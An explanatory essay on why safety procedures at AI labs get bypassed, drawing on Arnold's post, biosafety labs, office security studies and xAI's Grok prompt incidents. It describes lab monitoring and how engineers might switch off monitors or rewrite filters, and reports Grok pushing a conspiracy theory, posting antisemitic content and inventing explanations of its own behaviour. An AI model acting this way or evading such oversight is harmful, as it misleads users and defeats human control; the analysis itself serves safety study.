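# Why safety procedures are circumvented in AI labs, and which designs prevent it

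## How safety procedures fail when staff do not believe in them

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, rely on safety procedures to limit the harm those systems might do. A safety procedure is a required step, such as a review before a launch, a test for dangerous abilities, a rule about who may use a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant), or monitoring of what the model does. Nearly all of these steps depend on people. An engineer has to run the test, a reviewer has to read the result, and a manager has to accept the delay if the result is bad. A sensible procedure can therefore fail if the people who carry it out think it is pointless or if someone above them wants the product released.

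### The procedures and the people who carry them out

Most large labs publish a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of model capability to required tests and safeguards. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists nine companies whose frameworks include these capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

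The thresholds matter most at the release gate, the check that a model must pass before launch or wider use. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI holds back a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the gate earlier, so that a lab would produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

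Anthropic also has specialists assess the risks and executives decide. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and pass it to the board and to a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the risk. Outsiders cannot always tell who does the assessing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

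Access rules and monitoring apply between the gates. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had given a limited group access to a model built for long tasks, noticed problems, paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. Its monitoring includes automated reading of a model's written reasoning to flag dangerous behaviour, known as chain-of-thought monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Even this largely automated system therefore depends on the people on call being willing to stop a colleague's work.

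### Arnold's argument

In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (March 2023), Raymond Arnold asked whether staff would follow such procedures. Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, wrote the post six months before Anthropic adopted the first version of its policy. He criticised a plan then popular among labs: build a weak AI, use it to work out how to control a stronger one, and repeat, pausing whenever the next system looks too dangerous. He granted for the sake of argument that the technical half of the plan could work, but questioned its unstated assumption that the organisation would apply its own techniques every time.

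He starts from the fact that caution is slow and annoying. Every check takes time that researchers could spend on results, so employees who do not believe in the danger always have a reason to bypass checks or comply only on paper. It is difficult to hire only people who take the risk seriously, and difficult to train the others to do so. A lab also cannot simply demand obedience to its existing rules, because many of these procedures are security theatre, which looks protective but does little to reduce risk. Engineers who have sat through overzealous testing have learned to expect more of it. A lab therefore has to find practices that help and that its engineers have good reason to believe in.

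The warning signs that should prompt a pause are subtle, and people are especially slow to notice anything that would force them to abandon a major plan. Projects are also hard to stop once they are under way. Arnold recalls from his time as a manager how hard it is to think while people wait for direction, and he adds that employees may resist a pause if they don't know what it would mean for their jobs. If the lab pauses anyway, researchers who disagree and know how to advance the state of the art can quit and continue the dangerous work at a company with fewer restrictions, so the pause slows the lab without stopping the work.

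Arnold concludes that the lab needs buy-in from everyone with power over the project, including engineers whose only power comes from what they know. All of them have to believe that the risk is real and that the procedure reduces it. He expects people to cut corners unless they are committed to the "spirit" of the process as well as its letter. He thinks organisational culture has to be among a lab's top three priorities, but the lab employees he had talked to seemed to place it somewhere in the top seven.

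Much of this is a forecast. Arnold cites no incident at an AI lab, and he says he may not be able to argue persuasively for the "top three" claim, which he bases on a decade of trying to change how groups behave. His strongest point is that the conditions can fail separately. If a lab has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of six conditions, it has only about a 53% chance of meeting all six. The real figure would be higher if the conditions are correlated, and they probably are, since a lab that hires carefully is also more likely to notice trouble, although noticing trouble does not keep researchers from leaving.

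Later events partly support Arnold's view on pausing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run. A lab can evidently pause, but OpenAI did so after a security incident forced it to consider pausing, and for far less time than the indefinite halt Arnold had in mind.

### Biology laboratories

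For comparison, Arnold looked at biology laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A former lab worker told him that riskier experiments bring stricter requirements, and that safety measures inconvenience everyone and slow their work. According to this worker, staff put in as little safety effort as they can get away with, and laboratory heads argue for the lowest safety category they can defend.

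A director who gets the laboratory into a lower category changes which rules apply, so everyone in the building can then comply perfectly. Arnold presents this and a worker's skipping a step as one attitude, but they are different acts, because the worker breaks a rule.

In the replies to the post, Arnold reported that other biologists he had talked to considered their rules too strict. One rule required fifteen minutes of hand-washing after a spill on the hands. The biologists had a good idea of what they were handling and how dangerous it was, and they thought such rules were there to protect the institution from blame.

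Another reader's wife had worked with the COVID virus in a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. Staff there held master's or doctoral degrees and had to complete about a month of safety training and pass an exam before they could enter. They still put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits when the indicator showed it was due, put off replacing the ultraviolet lamps, and stayed through the night without proper sleep to finish experiments. According to rumour, someone had even taken a mobile phone inside.

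This account is second-hand, but it seems to conflict with the idea that people evade procedures because they never believed in the danger. These people had studied the danger and passed an exam on it. The reader's explanation was that confidence grows with each day on which nothing goes wrong, until a little carelessness seems reasonable. But a quiet period is poor evidence of safety. A laboratory with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year will get through ten years without one about 90% of the time, so ten quiet years barely help distinguish a 1% chance from zero. Staff still gain confidence from those years, so a lab that has convinced its employees of the danger cannot count on them staying convinced.

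### Token compliance, Goodharting and attrition

Arnold's argument involves three failures, each of which leaves a different trace. The first is token compliance, or lip service, which means performing the visible part of a procedure without serving its purpose. Suppose a lab requires a second engineer to read the safety test report before a model goes to outside customers. The engineer opens the sixty-page report, scrolls to the end and clicks "approved" after ninety seconds. The log records a completed review, with the engineer's name and the time.

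Goodharting is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Staff Goodhart a safety procedure when they improve the measure in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what it was supposed to track.

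A hypothetical lab requires engineers to close every serious safety finding within seven days. In March, testers file 20 serious findings and the engineers fix 12 in time, a score of 60%. In April, testers file 20 similar findings. The engineers again fix 12 in time, but they relabel the other eight as minor, so the rule no longer covers them and the score rises to 100%. Eight serious faults from April are still open, just as in March, but a manager who searches the database for serious findings will not see them.

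The engineers may have relabelled the findings innocently. Severity is often a judgement call, and a tired person on the sixth day can sincerely decide that a borderline finding is minor. A team can also Goodhart the rule without relabelling anything, by fixing the twelve easiest faults first because every closure counts the same. Goodharting is deliberate when an engineer knows that a finding is serious and changes its label to meet the deadline.

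The score is the same either way, so to tell the cases apart, someone would have to regrade a sample of the relabelled findings without knowing their deadlines, and check when the labels changed. A cluster of changes on days six and seven would suggest that the deadline influenced them, though only messages or testimony could show what the engineers knew. The distinction matters because Arnold's remedy, buy-in, gives people a reason not to cheat but does little to prevent innocent Goodharting by staff who already believe in the rule. To prevent that, the lab needs a better measure or someone to check the findings behind the score.

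Attrition here means staff leaving, especially for employers with fewer restrictions. Suppose a lab halts a training run for three months. The researcher who designed it joins a competitor in the second week and is running a similar one there by the end of the month. The first lab's records are in order, but the competitor now poses the same danger. Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies to explain why it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards regardless of what rivals do. It reasons that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

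Safety procedures also weaken when the staff who believe in them leave, because those are the people most willing to carry them out. In an online discussion among AI safety researchers in early 2025, one participant counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left the company. Another, who had talked to many people leaving labs they thought were not cautious enough, said that most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and that few left to protest.

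### Doubt about the risk and doubt about the procedure

Buy-in, in Arnold's sense, requires employees to believe both that the model could be dangerous and that the safety procedure reduces the danger. Some engineers think the model in front of them could not do serious harm, whatever the framework assumes. Others think the model might well be dangerous but that the review does nothing about it.

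Doubt about a procedure can arise in biosafety, where high-containment laboratories keep the air pressure inside lower than outside. Bennett and colleagues concluded in 2005 that inward airflow protected against cross-contamination in level 3 laboratories, but that the pressure difference itself did not. Findings like this have so far not changed accepted best practice. A technician who disregards a pressure reading for that reason may still fear the virus as much as anyone.

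An engineer who doubts the risk needs evidence about the model, such as a test in which it did something dangerous or an honest account of a near miss. If the engineer instead doubts the procedure, the lab needs to show that the review has caught something, or else repair or scrap it. Confusing the two kinds of doubt can make matters worse. Lecturing someone who doubts the procedure about catastrophe gives them another reason to resent an hour spent on a form they consider useless. Dropping a useful test to placate someone who doubts the risk removes the protection without changing their mind. In his reply about the biologists, Arnold suggested separating the definitely important rules from those that only protect the institution. That would help with doubt about procedures, but hardly at all with doubt about the risk.

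### The case for the doubters

Some of this doubt is well founded. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2025 discussion that it is really hard to know which safety policies a lab should adopt now. He said that many of the policies safety advocates had pushed for, including some of his own, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for a staged contest that everyone presents as real. He saw them as valuable costly signals, because a lab that bears an expense for safety shows outsiders that it takes the subject seriously, even if the measure does little to prevent harm. Ngo did want a few measures from OpenAI, most clearly better security.

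He did not name the policies he meant, so the remark is not evidence of what share of a lab's rules are for show. It is credible because he had argued for such rules himself. A rule that works as a signal may also be worth the trouble, but the lab should describe it to staff as a signal. An engineer who has lost a day to a supposed safeguard, and later learns that it was for show, has good reason to discount the next one.

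Staff who doubt the rules can also point to the motives of the people who propose them. In the same reply, Arnold admitted that he wanted AI development to slow down across the board, so piling on restrictions did not seem crazy to him. He rejected doing this inside a lab because it could not build the culture he wanted, and he expected senseless rules to provoke a backlash even if a government imposed them. Still, an engineer has some reason to suspect that some safety rules exist mainly to slow the work down. Real safeguards also use resources, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

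This is a good argument for changing procedures openly, but a much weaker one for workarounds, which are unofficial ways of getting work done that skip or weaken a procedure. An engineer who fakes a worthless review also hides the evidence that it is worthless, so the lab keeps it. The engineer may also be wrong about which reviews are worthless, and nobody would be able to notice.

### Culture, or orders from above

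Arnold calls the problem one of culture more than of process. Some of his readers disagreed. One argued that companies develop a culture of responsibility only when a regulator forces them to. Another thought culture too slow to change and too dependent on fallible people, and proposed that an AI system screen every job researchers submit to the training cluster and reject the dangerous ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from industrial disasters, treats culture as something that emerges from how an organisation works. In this view, culture affects which safety actions people see as available and legitimate, but does not carry out those actions. If that is right, a lab cannot add staff buy-in directly, as it can add a monitoring system.

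Outsiders also have trouble measuring whether staff believe in safety procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, at 90% for risk culture, xAI at 50% and Google DeepMind at 10%. The scores reflect what each published framework promises, such as a channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance, so a company could raise its score by adding a paragraph without changing its practice. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions is closer to practice, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which auditors find out whether people in the lab actively look for hidden faults before those faults cause an incident.

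Another explanation is that most engineers and safety staff do believe in the procedures, but leaders or launch dates override them. The director who argues the laboratory into a lower category fits this explanation better than Arnold's, and so does the way labs distribute authority. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, so an executive who goes ahead against the specialists' advice may not be breaking any rule.

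Arnold's explanation predicts that the people doing the work will start the bypass and hide it from their managers, and that they may leave for a laxer employer when a manager enforces the rule. The rival explanation predicts that managers will approve the bypass to meet a deadline, while staff object, complain to the press or resign. If the rival explanation is right, winning over engineers would change little. The lab would need someone whose refusal an executive cannot overrule, or the stop-work authority used in some other industries, which lets any employee halt unsafe work.

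Some failures fit neither account because nobody evaded or overrode a procedure. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every run in which models used tools, so a run could go unmonitored even when everyone followed the rules.

The explanations can also reinforce each other. Each time leaders waive a review to meet a launch date, they teach staff that the review is for show, and staff who believe that will not protest the next waiver. In any real case, then, it matters whether the staff's disbelief came before or after the first waiver.

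## Office security rules and the limits of employees' patience

Offices have had rules about passwords, encryption and suspicious email for decades, and researchers have closely studied how staff treat them. Like a lab's safety procedures, these rules take employees' time and guard against something that does not happen most days. Many of the employees who break them believe the danger is real, so offices are a good place to test Arnold's view that people bypass procedures because they lack buy-in.

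### Why staff wrote their passwords down

In the late 1990s a technology company wanted to know why it was spending so much on resetting forgotten passwords. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half of them from that company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may be higher.

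Security departments blamed weak and written-down passwords on carelessness, but the employees blamed the rules. Regular password changes are meant to limit the damage from a stolen password. One employee wrote the password down because it changed every month. Others chose passwords that were easy to guess, or numbered them (name1, name2, name3), then confused the versions and wrote those down too. Adams and Sasse concluded that forced changes made the organisation less secure overall. They also found that employees who had to get round one rule had less respect for the others.

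Ignorance also played a part. One employee thought a wife's maiden name made a safe password, and a manager who had never seen any hacking concluded that it was not a problem. The security departments were partly responsible, since they told staff as little as possible for fear of helping attackers. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords, which fits Arnold's view that belief in the risk matters. One person had worse motives, and used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would get the blame if anything went wrong.

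### A limited willingness to comply

Almost all employees will do a single small security task, but they face many of them. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the benefits and drawbacks they saw for themselves and for the organisation. The paper proposes that each employee has a "compliance budget", a limited willingness to comply that an organisation should manage as carefully as money.

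In this model, each rule whose burden seems to outweigh its benefit uses up part of the budget. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the research, adds that the burden accumulates across tasks and that the burden an employee perceives matters more than the measured time. Beautement and colleagues found that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls.

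Suppose an engineer will tolerate 30 minutes a day of security work that seems pointless. Logging in to systems takes ten minutes, encrypting files takes ten and filling in access forms takes five, so the engineer does all three. The company then adds a ten-minute check, which raises the total to 35 minutes, so the engineer skips a step. It may be the one that is easiest to skip unnoticed, even if it is the most useful of the four. A new rule can therefore make a company less safe even if the rule is sensible and everyone obeys it. The manager who approved it may never see the connection, because the workaround affects a different procedure.

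Seventeen interviews can show what reasons people give, but they cannot measure the size of a budget or show that one literally exists. The model also risks being circular, because if a workaround is the only sign of an exhausted budget, the model can explain every workaround after the fact. A proper test would be to add a burden for some randomly chosen staff and measure whether they became worse at following unrelated rules.

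### What a three-minute rule costs

Suppose a company with 500 engineers introduces a three-minute check that each engineer must complete twenty times a day. Each engineer loses an hour a day, so over 220 working days the company loses 110,000 hours, about as many as 62 people work in a year. If an hour costs the company $100, the check costs $11 million a year.

Suppose the rule cuts the annual chance of a $20 million data theft from 10% to 5%. It then prevents an average loss of $1 million a year, but costs eleven times that. The company would break even if it shortened the check to about 16 seconds. Alternatively, keeping the check for only the two most sensitive of the twenty daily occasions would cut the cost to $1.1 million, slightly more than the rule would save if those two occasions carry almost all the risk.

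If the loss is larger, the rule becomes worthwhile, but not for everyone. Suppose the theft would do $1 billion of damage, $200 million of it to the company and the rest to outsiders. An engineer who lost a job over the theft would be $100,000 worse off. The rule still lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points, and each of the 500 engineers contributes equally to that reduction.

| Whose point of view | Yearly cost of the rule | Loss if the theft happens | Expected loss avoided per year |
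|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, taken together | $11 million | $1 billion | $50 million |
| The company | $11 million | $200 million | $10 million |
| One engineer deciding whether to comply | 220 hours, worth $22,000 | $100,000 | $10 |

Together, the people affected gain more than four times what the rule costs. The company loses slightly and would drop the rule if it considered only its own accounts. The engineer gives up 220 hours for an expected benefit of $10. The company pays for those hours, but if managers judge engineers on finished work, an engineer who complies has to fall behind or make up the time in the evening. Changing the assumption of equal shares may not help, because if a thief needs only one lapse to get in, an engineer whose colleagues already skip the check achieves almost nothing by doing it.

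A workaround benefits the engineer in both versions of the example. In the first, it also saves the company money, but in the second, it exposes other people to a large loss. The engineer cannot tell from the check which situation they are in, because in both it takes three minutes and almost never finds anything.

### When ignoring advice is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made a similar calculation for the security advice given to ordinary internet users. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that advice does more harm than good unless the effort of following it is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim takes ten hours to clean up after it. The average user loses six minutes a year to the attack, so advice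 that stopped it completely would be worth following only if it took less than one second a day.

Much real security advice takes users more time than it saves them. Phishing is the use of fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim to it each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user. A user who spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing. Banks also refunded most of the stolen money, so much of this effort would have protected the banks. Herley could find no evidence that browser warnings about faulty website certificates had ever saved anyone from harm.

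Herley thought that most security advice had some benefit, and was not telling people to ignore security policies. Herley objected that experts placed no value on users' time and judged their advice against the worst case, while users responded to what usually happened. Herley thought users understood the actual risks better than the experts did.

That is plausible for phishing. It caught about 0.37% of the roughly 180 million American adults online each year, or more than 600,000 people, so researchers could count victims and most people could learn from their own experience or that of someone they knew. People can't learn about a rare catastrophe this way. Suppose a $100 billion disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and a rule removes a tenth of that risk. The rule prevents an average loss of $10 million a year, nearly enough to justify the $11 million check. But uneventful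 years would reassure staff who skipped the check, as they did in the biology laboratories, and skipping it would seem as sensible to them as ignoring a certificate warning. Herley's inequality still applies to such a risk, but users' behaviour is no longer evidence of which side is larger. An average also understates a loss from which nobody recovers, because there are no later years to make up for it.

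Herley's criticism of the experts also applies to safety teams. Nobody can measure a 1-in-1,000 chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the same rule saves only $100,000 a year and isn't worth the time it takes. A team that may assume any disaster it likes can justify any rule. Herley warned that it may be impossible to design worthwhile advice against very rare attacks if everyone has to follow it.

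The idea of a compliance budget, that staff will follow only so many rules, can help a lab choose which rules to keep. The lab can compare the rules with one another and keep those that remove the most risk per minute of staff time, which is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It can also limit a time-consuming rule to the people whose mistakes would matter most. If only ten of the 500 engineers can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a rule for those ten takes 2% as much staff time as a rule for everyone.

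### Substitutes for unworkable rules

Some employees who stop following a security rule still try to achieve its purpose. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important and that leaks could do harm, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Yet 47 described security rules that slowed their work, and 53 described rules that blocked it.

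One employee who had no encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards. Twelve people kept working copies on their own laptops because the company's remote connection was unreliable. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, but took some care over where they kept the paper. When the email filter blocked a document they needed, some asked the sender to disguise it as another type of file. This was the first trick that colleagues taught one employee.

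The researchers called these home-made arrangements "shadow security". Unlike in token compliance, the employee skips the required step, usually without the security department or senior managers knowing, but still tries to limit the risk. But employees only guard against risks they understand. Deleting a file from a memory stick does not stop somebody from recovering it, so the employee with the ordinary stick may have felt safer than they were.

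The compliance budget does not explain all of this behaviour. Thirteen people reported that staff used colleagues' logins because the company was slow to grant access. In one case a new team member waited about four months and got access shortly before leaving. Neither more patience nor a better understanding of why passwords matter would have let that person both follow the rule and do the job.

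Line managers knew about many of the workarounds and tolerated them because, like their staff, they cared more about output than security. They also had considerable formal power over security, since 29 employees said their managers decided who could see which data. But the three managers in the sample had received no security training. Staff and managers mostly agreed about the workarounds, while the security department did not know about them. This differs from both of the earlier explanations for failure at AI labs, in which staff hide a bypass from their managers or managers force one on unwilling staff.

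Eight staff members said that nothing seemed to come of the concerns they raised with the company. One of them had reported that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files. When people stop complaining, a security department may wrongly conclude that its rules work.

The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, and each count covers only those who happened to mention a problem, so the figures are not rates for the whole workforce. But the pattern also appears elsewhere. CPS-VO's *Science of Human Circumvention of Security* (2015), a summary of research in American healthcare, describes how researchers interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, who had found dozens of ways around security rules to get their work done.

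### Whether training helps

Companies often respond to unsafe behaviour with more training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this approach with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page. The training was either fixed advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

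The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups. The choice of email mattered far more, as about 2% of recipients fell for a message about resetting their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had just completed the yearly security course, which was mandatory for everyone, clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

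Most employees barely looked at the training. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks the timer may account for some of these. Employees completed only 24% of sessions.

The trial also gives some evidence about the compliance budget. If each session used up patience, people should have completed fewer of their later sessions, but they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of repeat ones. Ho and colleagues concluded that training fatigue was not the main problem and suggested that people treat security as secondary to whatever they are doing. These results count against the simplest version of the model, in which repeating a task wears people out, but they don't rule out the broader version, because other rules may have used up the staff's patience before the first email arrived.

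Getting people to finish the training might help a little. People who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than people who received one but didn't complete it, though those who finish may simply be more careful. The fixed pages showed no such benefit. Requiring people to finish may not work, since the yearly course was compulsory and had no measurable effect. Ho and colleagues suspected that some people complete a required course without paying attention.

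Proofpoint, whose platform delivered the training pages, replied that the results were predictable from learning science. The researchers accepted that very different training, such as live teaching, might do better, but they thought technical measures were probably a better investment for an organisation with limited money. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine website gives some protection even to an employee fooled by the email.

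### From offices to AI labs

The office studies weaken the case for relying only on employees' support for security. All 118 employees of the multinational accepted that leaks could do harm, but many worked around the rules anyway. An AI engineer who needs a colleague's login to finish an experiment is in much the same position, however seriously they take the risk from the model. In a lab with rules like these, fixing slow access systems and removing useless rules may prevent more workarounds than persuasion would.

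The compliance budget applies best to small steps that people meet constantly, such as access requests, routine code reviews and the approval prompts that AI agents show to engineers. It applies less well to a release gate, which a lab uses only a few times a year, too rarely for repetition to wear out people's patience. The way burdens are divided in the three-minute example is more relevant there, because the company pays for a delay while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on outsiders.

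The phishing trial applies less directly to skipped safety tests, because an employee who clicks on a fake email has made a mistake, whereas an engineer who skips a test usually does so knowingly. The trial gives a lab reason to doubt that a yearly course will make staff better at spotting problems, but it offers little evidence on whether explaining the reason for a test would persuade more of them to run it. The example of the careful staff at the construction firm suggests that it might, at least where people can see the threat for themselves.

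AI engineers also have more power over the security controls they work under than most office workers. An office worker can rename a file to get it past a filter, but an engineer may be able to rewrite the filter. An engineer who distrusts an official safety test might build a better one, which would be shadow security by an expert. Another might switch off a monitor because it slows an experiment. In either case, the safety team will go on believing that the original protection is in place unless the engineer tells them.

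## Changes to xAI's Grok that skipped review

In February and May 2025, xAI said that someone on its staff had changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, without approval. These two changes are the clearest public case of individual employees bypassing a lab's procedure, although almost everything known about how they happened comes from xAI. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It merged with the social network X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026. X users can tag Grok in a post to ask it a question, and it answers in public.

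### How one line reaches every user

Both changes were to Grok's system prompt. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* defines a system prompt as a set of instructions that a chatbot receives ahead of the user's messages. When someone asks about a baseball player, for example, the software puts the system prompt before the question and gives the model both as one text. The company's instructions therefore shape the answer, even though the user may never see them.

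An engineer can edit these instructions without retraining the model, and every later conversation starts from the new version. A bad line therefore affects all users at once, though the company can remove it just as quickly. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, says that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

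### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new line in its system prompt, which xAI let them see. VentureBeat credited the discovery to screenshots by a user called Wyatt Walls. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Some users had been asking Grok who spread the most misinformation on X.

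Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

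In this account, the employee was trying to improve the product and "thought it would help", as Babuschkin put it (The Decoder, 2025). The account doesn't make clear whether xAI required a review of prompt changes at the time. If it did, the employee evaded a procedure; otherwise, the employee showed poor judgement, but the company had let staff change a powerful control without review.

Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", because the prompts were open and users had caught the problem. But users caught it only after the line had begun to affect answers, and a second engineer could have read it before it went live.

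Visible prompts also show only part of how a company controls its chatbot. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be using other methods, such as further training, that don't appear in the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such methods.

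### May 2025: "white genocide"

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the targets of an organised killing campaign. One user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and another posted a picture of a dog, and both got replies about farm attacks. Grok sometimes apologised for going off topic and then returned to South Africa.

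Users could see the problem in Grok's public replies without knowing anything about its prompt. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, with documenting it first, and CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed it. The problem lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Many of the replies later disappeared from X.

xAI published its explanation the next day, and VentureBeat reproduced it in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this broke its internal policies and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". In such a review, another person checks an edit before it takes effect. The company had reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s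 xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also reported, but it did not name the person, publish the altered line or explain how the edit got past the review.

*Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that Grok told users its creators had instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative. Its later replies blamed a "rogue employee" and included a joke that Musk would not need to sneak around. These replies are not good evidence about who made the change, because chatbots readily make up explanations for their own behaviour and Grok had no obvious access to information about what happened inside the company.

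xAI promised three fixes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". A team would also watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

The second promise implies that at least one employee had previously been able to change the prompt without review. If an engineer's account can send an edit straight to the live product, a rule that every edit needs a second reader works only if the engineer chooses to follow it. Software that refuses any edit without a second person's approval removes that choice, at least for people who cannot change the software.

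### July 2025: a test of the fixes

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly and told users they "should notice a difference", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That weekend, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The antisemitic posts followed on 8 July. Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

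xAI apologised and gave a more detailed explanation than it had in May, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that fed instructions to Grok had unexpectedly brought back a set of old ones. After experiments to find which lines caused the posts, xAI blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". When a thread contained hate speech, Grok matched it.

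xAI blamed a faulty update and did not mention an unauthorised employee. On that account, the incident is best described as an authorised change that went wrong, with no review bypassed, although xAI did not say who had approved the update or whether a reviewer had seen the old instructions it restored.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, disputes part of this. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a lawsuit over Kim's dismissal, alleges that the posts came from "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to counter a supposed bias in the model, rather than from bad code. In both accounts instructions caused the posts, but the accounts differ on whether xAI used those instructions on purpose. Even if Kim is right, this was a company decision rather than an employee's workaround.

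The July posts showed weaknesses in the published prompts as a safeguard. Anyone could read the "politically incorrect" line, and The Verge reported on it the day before the posts, but readers could not stop the release. Willison, a software developer, pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the posts, was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. Until it did, outsiders could not be sure they were reading the instructions Grok was following.

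Monitoring did not stop the posts quickly either. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said it noticed the bad replies that morning and began investigating at once, so at least three hours passed before it switched Grok off. The company could have paused the bot before looking for the cause.

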